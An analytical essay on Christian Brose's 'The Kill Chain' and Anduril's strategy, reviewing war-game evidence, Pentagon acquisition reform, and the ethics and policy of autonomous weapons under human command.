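# Christian Brose's "The Kill Chain" and Anduril's strategic vision

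## Why Brose argues that the United States is losing its military advantage

In *The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare*, published in April 2020, Christian Brose argues that the United States is losing its military advantage to China, largely because of how Americans design and buy weapons. Brose wrote speeches for Secretary of State Colin Powell and then was chief speechwriter and policy adviser to Condoleezza Rice, according to his biography at CEPA, a Washington think tank. He advised Senator John McCain from 2009 and later ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon's programmes and spending, for four years. In 2018 he joined Anduril Industries, where he is now president and chief strategy officer. Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons, sensors, and the software that links them, so Brose had a commercial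 interest in the remedy he proposed.

The book quickly found readers in the armed services. Martin Cook (2020), reviewing *The Kill Chain* for the Naval War College, wrote that it "should be required reading for defense scholars and military officers". Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, called it "important and highly readable" in The National Interest's *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III* (2020). *Accelerate Change or Lose*, which General Charles Q. Brown wrote in August 2020 as the new head of the Air Force, listed the book first among recent warnings that American advantages in war were eroding.

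### What a kill chain is

Brose defines a kill chain as three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting to achieve an objective. In a passage that Zakheim quotes, he writes that the result is more often non-violent, which might mean jamming a radar or moving a ship out of danger. Others use the term more narrowly. T. X. Hammes (2021), reviewing *The Kill Chain* for the National Defense University, took a kill chain to mean the steps from locating an enemy target to killing it. Brose's wider definition lets him judge satellites, software and headquarters by the same standard as missiles.

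Much of the argument also relies on the terms "platform" and "battle network". A platform is a single large military vehicle, such as a ship, tank or aircraft. A battle network is the sensors, communications, decision-makers and weapons that together carry out kill chains. A fighter jet can complete a kill chain alone, since its radar finds the target, its pilot decides and its missile strikes. Sakata (坂田), in a review of *The Kill Chain* for a Japanese air force journal, explains that Brose thinks this is fragile because shooting down the jet removes all three steps at once. Spreading the steps over many machines removes that single target, but it gives the enemy more communication links to attack.

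Brose bases his argument on four premises. China, and to a lesser extent Russia, has built forces to break American kill chains. American power depends on a small number of expensive platforms, which rely on bases, satellites and data links that are exposed to attack. In war games against China, the United States almost always loses. And the problem persists because the people who buy weapons for the United States have little incentive to buy different ones.

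### Forces built to break the American kill chain

The first premise has a long history inside the Pentagon. Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals. In the early 1990s, as Sakata recounts from the book, Marshall took up a Soviet idea called the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that connects distant sensors to precise long-range weapons and so shortens the kill chain. From 1999 his office ran war games set in 2025–2030 against an unnamed opponent of equal strength, which the players took to be China. By 2001 the games suggested that China could acquire the same technology, find American forces quickly and destroy them from far away. Donald Rumsfeld, the new defence secretary, had begun to act on this when the attacks of 11 September shifted the Pentagon's attention to terrorism. Meanwhile, China studied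 how the United States had fought since the Gulf War of 1991 and armed itself accordingly.

In 2020, the most striking products of that effort were hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Zakheim highlights the DF-17, a missile with a range of perhaps 1,550 miles that threatens American aircraft carriers, and cites a Pentagon official's estimate that China had run about twenty times as many hypersonic tests as the United States in a decade. Russia had also fielded hypersonic weapons, but Brose treats it as a declining state and China as a kind of rival the United States has not faced before. The Soviet economy never exceeded about 40 per cent of the American one, whereas China has an economy comparable in size to America's and its own technology industry.

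Later evidence mostly supports Brose on China. Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, drew attention to conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, a growing nuclear arsenal and more aircraft carriers. The carriers fit Brose's argument slightly less well, since he expects modern missiles to sink such ships. China may want them for waters where it expects less opposition.

Russia supports Brose's argument less well than it seemed to in 2020. Brose admired how Russian forces in Ukraine after 2014 had linked old artillery to drones and mobile phones. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, a war-game study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) observe that Russia's much-praised modernisation did not make its army effective in the invasion of 2022. They also recall the Cold War "bomber gap", when American analysts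 overcounted Soviet bombers because the same planes flew repeatedly past a May Day crowd. A list of an enemy's weapons is poor evidence of how well it will fight, and Brose's first premise relies heavily on such lists.

### Expensive platforms and exposed bases

In Cook's summary of the second premise, the United States relies on costly, easily targeted aircraft carriers and on short-range fighters that need refuelling aircraft, which are just as easy to target. It also assumes it will have months to move its forces across an ocean undisturbed. In the book's imagined war, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How China is positioning to neuter America's military status as top dog*, lasers, jammers and missiles knock out the satellites and leave many American units "deaf, dumb, and blind". Missiles hit aircraft before they can take off, and the carriers must sail away from China to stay out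 of range.

In the CSIS study, Cancian and colleagues quantified part of this problem by simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. In their main scenario, about 90 per cent of American, Japanese and Taiwanese aircraft losses happened on the ground. The US Navy lost two carriers and between 7 and 20 other major warships every time they played that scenario.

These ships sank even though the designers made generous assumptions about their defences. They gave each defensive missile a 70 per cent chance of stopping an incoming one and had ships fire two at a time, so each pair stopped 91 per cent of incoming missiles (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). With repeated attempts, only 5.6 per cent of subsonic missiles got through. But the attackers fired so many that the ships ran out of interceptors. Ships have done worse in real combat. Of 124 missiles launched since 1967 at warships that were alert and defending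 themselves, 34 hit, or 27 per cent. Yet when the designers raised the hit rate to 25 per cent for both sides, China suffered more, because an invasion fleet puts more ships within reach of missiles.

Some of the most expensive platforms did very well. American submarines got in among the Chinese fleet and sank much of it, and bombers flying from distant bases launched missiles from beyond the reach of Chinese defences. Platforms in these games were usually lost because they were within range of Chinese missiles, and their price mattered mainly because there were so few replacements. Some of the remedies are also ordinary and don't need a new kind of battle network. Cancian and colleagues estimate that 400 more hardened aircraft shelters would cost $2.4 billion, and they found that spreading aircraft across civilian airports also cut losses.

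The evidence for Brose's argument about replacement is stronger. Peck (2026), in *US couldn't repair battle-damaged ships in war with China, study finds*, reports that a study by RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon, concluded that the Navy could not quickly return damaged warships to combat. The CSIS game is less useful for assessing his claims about satellites and data links, because its designers assumed that cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons would be moderately effective. No player therefore had to fight through the near-total loss of communications that Brose fears most.

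### The war games

In the book's best-known sentence, Brose writes that in American war games against China over the previous decade, "we have lost almost every single time". He adds that this is common knowledge in the Pentagon but not in Congress. He gives no details of the games. Sakata checked the evidence for the wider claim of lost dominance and found Senate testimony of June 2017 by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a RAND report from the same year, and the unspecified games.

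Cancian and colleagues collect several officials' public remarks about such games. David Ochmanek of RAND said in 2019 that in games against Russia and China the United States "gets its ass handed to it". General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that in one game a team playing China "ran rings around us", partly because the American side lost its networks almost at once. In 2021 General Clinton Hinote of the Air Force said that the trend over a decade of games was towards "losing faster". These accounts may come from fewer independent witnesses than it seems, because Brose, according to PopMatters, describes a 2018 Senate briefing at which a former Obama official used almost the same phrase as Ochmanek.

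These remarks leave out when the imagined war took place, what the players had to assume, and what counted as losing. Cancian and colleagues note that the Pentagon sets many of its games up to twenty years ahead to test future purchases, and that the results that reach the public often favour programmes the sponsoring agency already wants. In his own paper, Brown warns that war games point to "mission failure" unless the Air Force changes, but he is also arguing for changes to its budget.

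CSIS designed its game so that outsiders could inspect it. Players acted as military commanders and could not make political or nuclear decisions. Fixed rules, some based on past landings such as Normandy and Okinawa and others on weapons data, determined the result of each battle. Most games covered about three weeks of fighting. The team played 24 games, three with the assumptions it thought most likely and the rest with some of those assumptions changed. It judged the outcome by whether Taiwan kept its autonomy, regardless of losses.

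| Scenario | Outcome | US aircraft lost (average) | US ships lost (average) | Chinese ships lost (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest assumptions (3 games) | Two decisive Chinese defeats; one stalemate leaning against China | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Assumptions favouring China (most of the games) | Three decisive Chinese defeats; the others mostly stalemates | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Assumptions favouring the United States (2 games) | Two quick Chinese defeats | 200 | 8 | 129 |
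| Taiwan fights alone (1 game) | Chinese victory after ten weeks | None | None | 34 |
| Japan neutral, US bombers neutralised (1 game) | Chinese victory | No total given | 62 | No total given |

Cancian and colleagues count 19 games that favoured China in one place and 18 in another, but China did not take Taipei or more than a quarter of the island in any of them. Even so, they estimate that the United States would suffer about half as many casualties in three weeks as it did in twenty years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

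Their explanation of the gap between these results and the Pentagon's is plausible. Officers often design games to find weaknesses or to shake players out of complacency, and Ochmanek has said that the losing games do not necessarily show how a war would go. Many games cover only the first few days, when American forces are weakest. Models built on the performance of individual weapons may also underestimate the difficulty of landing an army on a defended coast and keeping it supplied. In the most likely scenario, China ended with about 30,000 troops ashore, supplied only by airdrops.

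The CSIS result also depends partly on an assumption its designers were unsure about. American aircraft used up their whole stock of about 450 specialised anti-ship missiles within a week, and the main scenario assumed that the JASSM-ER, a far more plentiful missile, could also hit ships at sea. When the designers removed only that ability, China still did badly, but the game ended in stalemate more often, and further pessimistic assumptions made the results worse for the United States. Brose's sentence is probably an accurate description of what tends to happen in Pentagon games, but it goes well beyond the public evidence as a forecast of how a war over Taiwan would end.

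Official statements since then have repeated the claim without adding much that outsiders can check. Pete Hegseth said "we lose every time" in November 2024, before he became defence secretary. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him describing a "perfect record" over the past decade, wording so close to Brose's that he may have been echoing the book. In December 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) described a *New York Times* editorial about a classified Pentagon assessment, the "Overmatch brief", which pointed to American dependence on expensive, vulnerable weapons and fragile supply chains. According to Asia Times, the "Overmatch brief" predicted that the United States would lose a major war over Taiwan under current conditions, and that China could destroy American aircraft, large ships and satellites early on. This is strong support for Brose from people with access to secret intelligence, but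 it comes from the Office of Net Assessment, where the argument began, so it is hardly an independent opinion.

Newer war games have mostly been about different questions. *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) describes a June 2026 game in which the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, tested an imagined American air force of 2036. CSIS has played 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which it presented in *Report Launch*. Taiwan's energy supply was the weakest point in those games, according to Peck (2025) in *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns*. A faster kill chain would not directly relieve a fuel shortage.

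Justin Lynch, a former army officer who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks that Brose treats kill chains as the only thing that decides wars and so confuses combat with war. The CSIS results tend to support his view, because political decisions helped determine who won. China won when the United States stayed out, and also when Japan refused the use of its bases and American bombers were out of action.

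### Why the failure persists

Hammes quotes Brose's four reasons why so little changed even though the danger has been clear since the 1990s: an acquisition system built to avoid risk and account for costs, a consolidated defence industry that keeps newcomers out, a rift between the Pentagon and technology companies, and a failure to imagine that American dominance could end. The first is the most important, and it operates through a budget process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE).

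Robert McNamara introduced the original version of the Pentagon's planning and budgeting process as defence secretary in the 1960s. When Brose was writing, a new weapon went through the process in roughly the following order. One of the armed services wrote a requirement, which stated what the weapon must do. During planning, Pentagon leaders set priorities based on strategy and threats. During programming, the service fitted the weapon and its expected costs into a five-year spending plan, where a funded project becomes a "program of record". During budgeting, officials turned the first year of that plan into a detailed request, and Congress then approved the money item by item. Only then could the programme office sign a contract to buy the weapon in quantity. During execution, the last phase, officials tracked how the money was spent.

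Suppose an officer finds a promising drone in early 2020 and the requirement takes a year to approve. The service can include the drone in the plan it assembles in mid-2021, the president can request the money in early 2022, and the money arrives in October 2022 if Congress is on time. By then the manufacturer may have a much better drone or have gone out of business.

Officials also cannot easily change course along the way. Congress lets the Pentagon move less than 1 per cent of its budget between accounts, as Zakheim notes from the book, and larger changes need the consent of several committees. Zakheim saw the effects himself in 2001, when Rumsfeld held a meeting about redirecting a tenth of the budget and a senior officer said flatly that it was impossible. Sakata draws out a subtler problem in Brose's account, which is that officials specify weapons by the measurements they already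 know and so tend to screen out unfamiliar technology.

Career incentives also discourage risk. A programme manager usually moves on after two or three years and wants to leave without a failure on the record. Brose concedes that the law already allows managers to move faster and take more risk, but says they rarely do. Zakheim cites two men who stayed long enough to recover from mistakes: Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for decades, and Wayne Meyer, who stayed with the Aegis air-defence system as he rose from captain to admiral. Zakheim also describes how, in November 2001, he moved less than $100 million to a neglected explosive weapon for use against caves in Afghanistan, working under the same rules that others blamed for delays. Troops had the weapon by the following spring.

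The Pentagon also gives companies little incentive to work with it. Start-ups struggle with the paperwork and slow payments, and large technology firms see little reason to bother with a small, difficult customer. Hammes repeats the book's comparison of the $70 billion a year that big technology firms spend on innovation with the Pentagon's $5 billion. The $5 billion must cover only a narrow category, since the Pentagon's research and development budget was around $100 billion in 2020. But the military does lag in computing. Brose reckons that the F-35 fighter's computers run at one eight-hundredth of the speed of the most modern systems.

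Daniel Sukman (2021), reviewing *The Kill Chain* while teaching at the Joint Forces Staff College, argues that Brose ignores some of the purposes of the rules that slow acquisition, such as proper testing. He cites as a warning Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan in the 2000s for a family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors. The Army committed to the programme before much of the technology worked, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009 after spending roughly $18 billion. The example is especially relevant to Brose's argument because Future Combat Systems was itself a battle network. Sukman also objects that Brose wants new machines before anyone has tested a concept for fighting with them.

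Brose has a partial answer. As Sakata reports, he accepts that weapons need careful development and testing, but he objects to putting very different products through the same cautious procedure. Future Combat Systems was also one enormous programme, close to the opposite of the many small bets he favours. Still, Sukman is right that speed can hide failure, and even formal tests can mislead. Cancian and colleagues note that the AIM-7 air-to-air missile hit its target in 71 per cent of trials before the Vietnam War, but 9 per cent of the time in combat.

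Lynch's other complaint is about responsibility. He sees Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy, "rule by Nobody," throughout the book. McCain, one of the most powerful senators of his generation, could not fix the system, and General Mark Milley, the Army's most senior officer, could not speed up the choice of a new pistol. Brose insists that nearly everyone involved is hardworking and well-meaning, blames none of them, and recommends working within the system they run. Lynch cannot see why the same people under much the same rules would produce a different result. If leaders already have the authority they need, either they have failed to use it or something else is stopping them, and Brose never quite decides which. The most likely obstacle is Congress, whose members protect weapons made in their districts. Hammes points out that Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services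 Committee, does not suggest how to change those incentives.

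## Large numbers of autonomous machines under human command

Brose's remedy is a force with many more machines, most of them cheap, in which each person commands many. He explained it in May 2020 to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, which published their conversation as *Transcript* (2020). Nobody sits in the drones that the United States already flies, but people on the ground still do much of the work that makes each one useful. Brose says that tens of thousands of people in the American military process and pass on what sensors collect. Under this arrangement, adding a thousand drones would also mean adding the crews and analysts to support them.

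The main benefit Brose expects from autonomous machines is mass. For decades the United States accepted smaller numbers because its aircraft could evade radar, enter enemy territory and fire a few very accurate shots. Brose thinks hiding will become harder and American forces will face larger waves of incoming weapons, so numbers will matter again. He is fairly relaxed about wars of attrition, in which each side wears the other down, provided that the United States can fight them "smarter and cheaper". The other benefit is speed, because a force that completes many kill chains quickly gives enemy commanders more problems than they can handle.

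Clark had seen some of this in his own war games. Players liked to swamp the enemy's defences with expendable machines, but they also wanted a smaller number of better ones to strike command posts and long-range sensors while the enemy was busy. He thought that even a force with a tenth of its strength in unmanned systems would get much better results. Brose said that the best battle network might even consist entirely of old equipment used in new ways. That position is more moderate than the one Hammes found in the book, that new technologies are making American platforms obsolete.

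### A forward base under attack

Brose's example of a problem worth solving is how an American base near China could survive a large missile attack. He wants to make it less likely that such bases are "smoking holes in the ground" after 48 hours of war, and says he does not care how anyone does it. The way American air defence generally works suggests which tasks machines could take over.

| Step | Who does it now | What machines could take over |
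|---|---|---|
| Understand | Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and distant crews check the alert. Radar crews near the base track what they can see, and people reconcile the different pictures. | Software combines data from satellites, radars, ships and drones, and separates missiles from decoys. |
| Decide | A missile battery's crew identifies each object and approves the shots, under rules from a higher headquarters. | Software predicts where each missile will land, ignores those that will miss, and assigns an interceptor or jammer to each of the others. |
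| Act | The battery fires. Other staff separately send aircraft away and people into shelters. | Launchers, jammers and drones respond together, and software orders second shots at whatever gets through. |

Most of the commander's work would then come before the attack. She would decide whether protecting the fuel store takes priority over protecting the runway, where the weapons may fire, which aircraft they must never shoot at, and how many interceptors to save for the next attack. During the attack she could change those instructions or stop the firing.

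Arithmetic shows why Brose thinks a person cannot approve every shot. A ground radar may first detect a low-flying cruise missile about 40 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile arrives 160 seconds later. If 60 arrive together, someone approving the shots one by one has less than three seconds for each. Airborne sensors would give more warning, but the enemy could use up the extra time by firing more missiles.

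Parts of this idea are decades old. The Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which its computer can fire unless the crew intervenes. The larger change would be to connect many different sensors and weapons so that software could choose among all of them. Brose's force needs cheap weapons as much as clever software, because faster decisions do not help once launchers are empty. The ships in the CSIS war games sank because they ran out of interceptors.

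### What human command means

Brose calls this arrangement "human command, machine control", a phrase he credits to Clark and Dan Patt. People set the goals and limits, and machines direct the detailed tasks. The Pentagon more often uses the term "manned-unmanned teaming", in which, for example, a pilot flies alongside drones. Brose dislikes that term because it puts the person and the machine on an equal footing. He also thinks the existing law and procedures for military command still apply to autonomous machines. Armies already have superiors who give orders and subordinates who carry them out, and he thinks machines can take over some of the subordinates' work within the same structure.

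Lynch points out that in the force Brose describes, machines would also guide lower-ranking people, much as Uber's software directs its drivers. The formula of machines under human command therefore describes the top of the hierarchy better than the bottom, where a soldier who gets a software instruction to reload a particular launcher still has a human commander but may have no quick way to ask that commander why.

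Human command also has to work when communications fail, and Brose expects China to attack communications first. Clark suggested that the United States could rely on "mission command", in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and trust them to improvise. A junior officer cut off from headquarters could then keep fighting with whatever machines were still in reach. Brose agreed that this was an American advantage over a top-down Chinese military, but said American forces would have to relearn it. Losing communications also makes autonomy harder to limit, because humans cannot approve the actions of a drone that has lost contact, so its instructions must already cover whatever it is likely to encounter.

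### The ethical argument

Brose bases his ethical case on a definition of autonomy, which he told Clark describes a relationship in which a person delegates tasks to "someone or something". Commanders have always delegated the use of force to people who might make mistakes. They come to trust those people through training and tests, and Brose sees no reason to judge machines differently. He therefore does not require perfection. In Hammes's summary, an autonomous weapon need only make better decisions than people do under the stress of combat. If it does, insisting on a human decision would lead to more mistaken killings.

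This is a reasonable standard for the base under attack, where the targets are missiles and a late decision may kill everyone on the base. It is harder to apply elsewhere. The relevant comparison is often a soldier with good software and a little more time, who is harder to outperform than an exhausted soldier acting alone. Even if a machine makes half as many errors per decision as a person, total errors rise tenfold when a much larger force makes twenty times as many decisions. A fault in shared software can also appear in every machine at once, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another.

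Testing is the weakest part of the analogy with soldiers. An enemy will study the machines and look for situations that their testers never tried. The Pentagon has recognised this problem since its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, which listed jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Soldiers can fail in new situations too, but they can often tell that something is odd and hold back. Brose could reply that regular tests against people playing the enemy would expose many faults, and he does want annual competitions under realistic conditions. These would help, but success in them is limited evidence that a machine will cope with tactics it hasn't faced.

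Another difficulty is deciding who is responsible for what the machines do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, and whether the commander who approved the first target is responsible if the swarm breaks the laws of war in doing so. Under Brose's model, she is responsible in principle because she set the limits, but a court would still have to decide whether she could have foreseen what the swarm did within them.

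Speed may also leave the human commander with little to do but agree. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. A person was formally in charge, but that did little to protect the Tornado. Brose would have people make the important decisions earlier, when there is time to think. That is more honest than pretending someone can judge 60 shots in under three minutes, but it means human command will only be as good as the commander's guesses about what will happen.

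### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Its first major revision took effect on 25 January 2023 (Scharre 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*). Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive.

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. If it is operator-supervised, a person monitors it and can stop it. All of these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined that phrase precisely. According to Tan, American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately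 flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which weapons need an additional review by senior officials, though many people believe it bans some kinds. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against a sudden or very large attack are exempt from this review if they do not target people. Brose's example of the forward base therefore fits within existing policy fairly easily. A swarm that searches for its own targets in enemy territory would normally need the review.

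The review may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a clause that lets senior officials waive it "in cases of urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. In July 2026, Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no official statement ruling it out. Whiplash, a project to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

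On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz observe that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That sounds close to Brose's model, but the memorandum's paragraph on accountability is mainly about free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and does not settle who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

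CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for a wider definition that would treat an AI-enabled kill chain as itself a weapon system. This would matter a great deal for the force Brose proposes. If software chooses the target and a simple missile flies to it, a policy that applies only to the missile will not cover the most important decision.

The Pentagon is reorganising for this kind of war. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. By early December, an internal memo had set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In Congress, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association,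 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

International limits on autonomous weapons look less likely. In September, American and Russian opposition cast doubt on whether talks on these weapons would produce an agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this. China said that AI should stay "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither wording would clearly rule out Brose's force,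 since a commander who sets limits in advance is involved in some sense. Such a vague promise also does little to test Brose's 2020 prediction that China would be more willing than the United States to delegate such decisions to machines.

### Defense without dominance

In a chapter called "Defense Without Dominance", Brose argues that the United States should aim to deny China military dominance and put that goal ahead of every other defence priority. Sukman describes this as a move from a culture of offence to one of defence. American forces would stop assuming that they could control the air and sea near China, or that the United States itself would be safe from attack. According to Hammes, Brose expects only parity with China even with his reforms, but thinks parity would be enough to deter a war in the Pacific.

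Defence without dominance makes most sense for Taiwan, where the defenders would only have to stop enough of the fleet to defeat the invasion. In the CSIS war games, China usually failed to take the island despite heavy American losses, which is roughly how such a defence would turn out.

Brose expects no time for a long build-up, so he wants nearly all the necessary forces in position before a war begins, including large numbers of autonomous systems and missiles in Asia and Europe. He eventually wants factories there too, to replace losses.

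Mitchell White, a former army officer, thinks this contradicts the rest of the book's argument. In *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* (The Strategy Bridge, 2021), he points out that Brose criticises the military for depending on moving forces overseas, then proposes another large overseas deployment, much like the one before the Gulf War of 1991. White adds that the United States would need to dominate the surrounding land, air and networks to protect these forces and factories. He is right about the factories, which cannot move and would make obvious targets. He is less persuasive about the weapons, because small launchers and drones can scatter and hide in ways an air base cannot. Allies such as Japan would still have to consent to both.

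### What the reviewers found missing

White also complains that Brose never discusses cyber security, and says the words "cyber" and "security" never appear together in the book's prose. Brose does cover cyber weapons, as Hammes notes, but not how to defend against them. This is a serious gap, because an enemy who corrupted the software behind thousands of machines could disable them all, or perhaps turn them on the wrong targets. In the Hudson conversation, Brose wanted the government to define common interfaces so that different companies' products could work together. That would help the Pentagon replace a bad component quickly, but each new connection is also a possible way in for an attacker.

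Lynch complains that Brose confuses combat with war, and Iraq is his best example. If the United States had built Brose's force in the 1990s, Lynch writes, it might have beaten Saddam Hussein's army even faster in 2003 and then made the same political mistakes. Hammes similarly objects that Brose leaves out other influences on war, including strategy, resources, operational concepts and training.

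Brose spoke to Clark before these reviews appeared, but some of his remarks apply to them. He wanted the Pentagon to judge equipment by the outcomes it produces, and he counted the experience of American troops among the country's greatest advantages. But he meant military outcomes, such as closing kill chains faster or keeping a base in operation. That limitation matters less for Taiwan than it did for Iraq, because sinking an invasion fleet would come close to achieving the political goal. Still, China could respond with a blockade or a longer war, and Brose says little about how such a war would end.

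Sukman calls it a "fool's errand" to buy all these machines without a tested concept for using them. Besides Future Combat Systems, he cites "effects-based operations", a doctrine under which commanders planned attacks by predicting their effects on the enemy as a whole. General James Mattis dropped it at Joint Forces Command in 2008, partly because enemies were too unpredictable. The same unpredictability could frustrate Brose's hope of overwhelming the enemy's decision-making.

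Clark's war games are a partial answer, since their players found a mix of cheap and better machines that worked, but a war game lacks the real jamming and broken equipment of a field exercise. Brose's proposal for yearly competitions on specific problems, such as defending a base, would provide some of the missing tests. He told Clark that older equipment would make up much of the force at first, which leaves time to change course if the concept fails. But his warnings about China create pressure to buy before the results are known.

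### People in an unmanned war

White worries that large-scale remote warfare may arrive before politics has adapted to it. Michael Ferguson, an American army officer and historian, raises a similar concern in *Ghost in the Machine* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), where he argues that Western countries have put too much faith in machines as a substitute for people. The United States had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, its smallest force since 1940, and Ferguson doubts that drones can make up for the smaller numbers in a major war.

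Ferguson's evidence is mostly historical. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to make up for having fewer troops, but they were of little use in small wars. American leaders also expected technology to reduce the need for soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, but ended up sending more than 100,000 to each. Ferguson thinks machines could even make wars easier to start and harder to end, because a government that loses few of its own people faces less pressure to stop. He points out that the United States carried out at least 108 air strikes in Somalia between 2017 and 2019 with very little public debate.

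Ferguson notes that keeping a person in charge does not guarantee restraint, since people in democracies chose to firebomb Tokyo and destroy Hiroshima, and his main fear is not that machines will escape human command. He also expects enemies who cannot reach soldiers to attack the people who build and maintain the weapons. In 2024, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms company that supplied Ukraine. The staff of Brose's overseas factories would face the same danger.

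These arguments are strongest for wars in which an army must take or hold territory. But Brose's central case is a war at sea to stop an invasion, where Taiwan would supply most of the ground troops and sinking ships would matter more than occupying towns. Ferguson's point about political pressure also applies there. If the first American losses were unmanned, leaders in both countries might think a clash risked little, and learn too late that the other side considered it more serious.

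## Brose's plan for buying cheap weapons in large numbers

In the book, Brose proposed setting aside about 5 per cent of the defence budget, almost $40 billion, for innovation. As Hammes describes the plan, leaders would define specific military problems and put a senior official in charge of each. Government laboratories, the armed services, established contractors and start-ups would then compete to solve them. The solution that most improved the speed, accuracy and effectiveness of the kill chain would win.

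Brose told Clark that Pentagon leaders should hold back money each year to buy whatever won. A company that lost could return the next year with something better. He also thought the government worried too much about limiting profits. He said it would rather pay $1 billion for something that earns the contractor 2.5 per cent than $400 million for something that earns 20 per cent. In that example, the cheaper deal would save taxpayers $600 million while raising the contractor's profit from $25 million to $80 million.

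Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned Brose's attention to production. Within months, Ukrainian forces used up a decade's output of some American anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, and replacements would take two and a half years to reach the battlefield. In *Moneyball Military*, a paper the Hoover Institution published in September 2023, Brose mentions kill chains mainly as something China wants to break. He had already wanted large numbers of weapons in 2020, but now his main concern was whether American industry could supply them.

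### How the Moneyball Military would work

The name comes from the Oakland Athletics, a baseball team that won games on the lowest payroll in its league by rethinking how it chose players. Brose would keep PPBE for warships and fighter jets, whose designs change slowly and which only governments buy. He would remove drones, small satellites, military software and cheap cruise missiles from it. The Pentagon would treat these as consumable goods, use them for a few years and then buy better ones.

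Brose also wants combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in regions such as the Pacific, to choose their own consumable weapons. The Army, Navy and Air Force buy nearly all American weapons, and the commands have to use what they get. Under his plan, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, would do much of the buying for the commands.

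Suppose the Pacific command wants to track ships across a large stretch of sea. Under PPBE, one of the services might write a requirement for a drone with a certain speed and altitude. Under Brose's plan, the command would say how much sea it needs to watch and for how long, and the government would announce roughly how much it planned to spend. Companies would bring working products, and the command's own people would try them out and pick a few winners. Each winner would get a fixed-price contract for a few years of production. The government would then hold a larger competition, which newcomers could also enter. Companies would pay for most of the development themselves, hoping for larger profits than cost-plus contracts allow.

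Brose wanted tens of billions of dollars added to the defence budget for this, a sum comparable to what the United States had spent helping Ukraine over two years. He admitted that the first purchases might make only a marginal difference in combat.

The plan depends on companies trusting the Pentagon to keep buying, because a company that has developed an anti-ship drone can sell it to only a few other customers, all of them allied governments. This favours companies like Anduril, whose investors can absorb several losses. Fixed prices are also dangerous when a product is far from finished, and Boeing lost billions of dollars this way on the KC-46 refuelling aircraft. Brose reduces that risk by asking for products that need only minor changes, but he may overestimate how many exist.

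### Missiles and Teslas

Brose's favourite production example is the JASSM-ER, the air-launched cruise missile whose ability to hit ships mattered so much in the CSIS war games. For 2022 the Air Force requested 525 missiles, the most the production line could make, at an average of $1.35 million each. A single Tesla factory was making 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at about $37,000 each. Brose finds it hard to believe that the missile is more complex than the car, or that it should cost 36 times as much.

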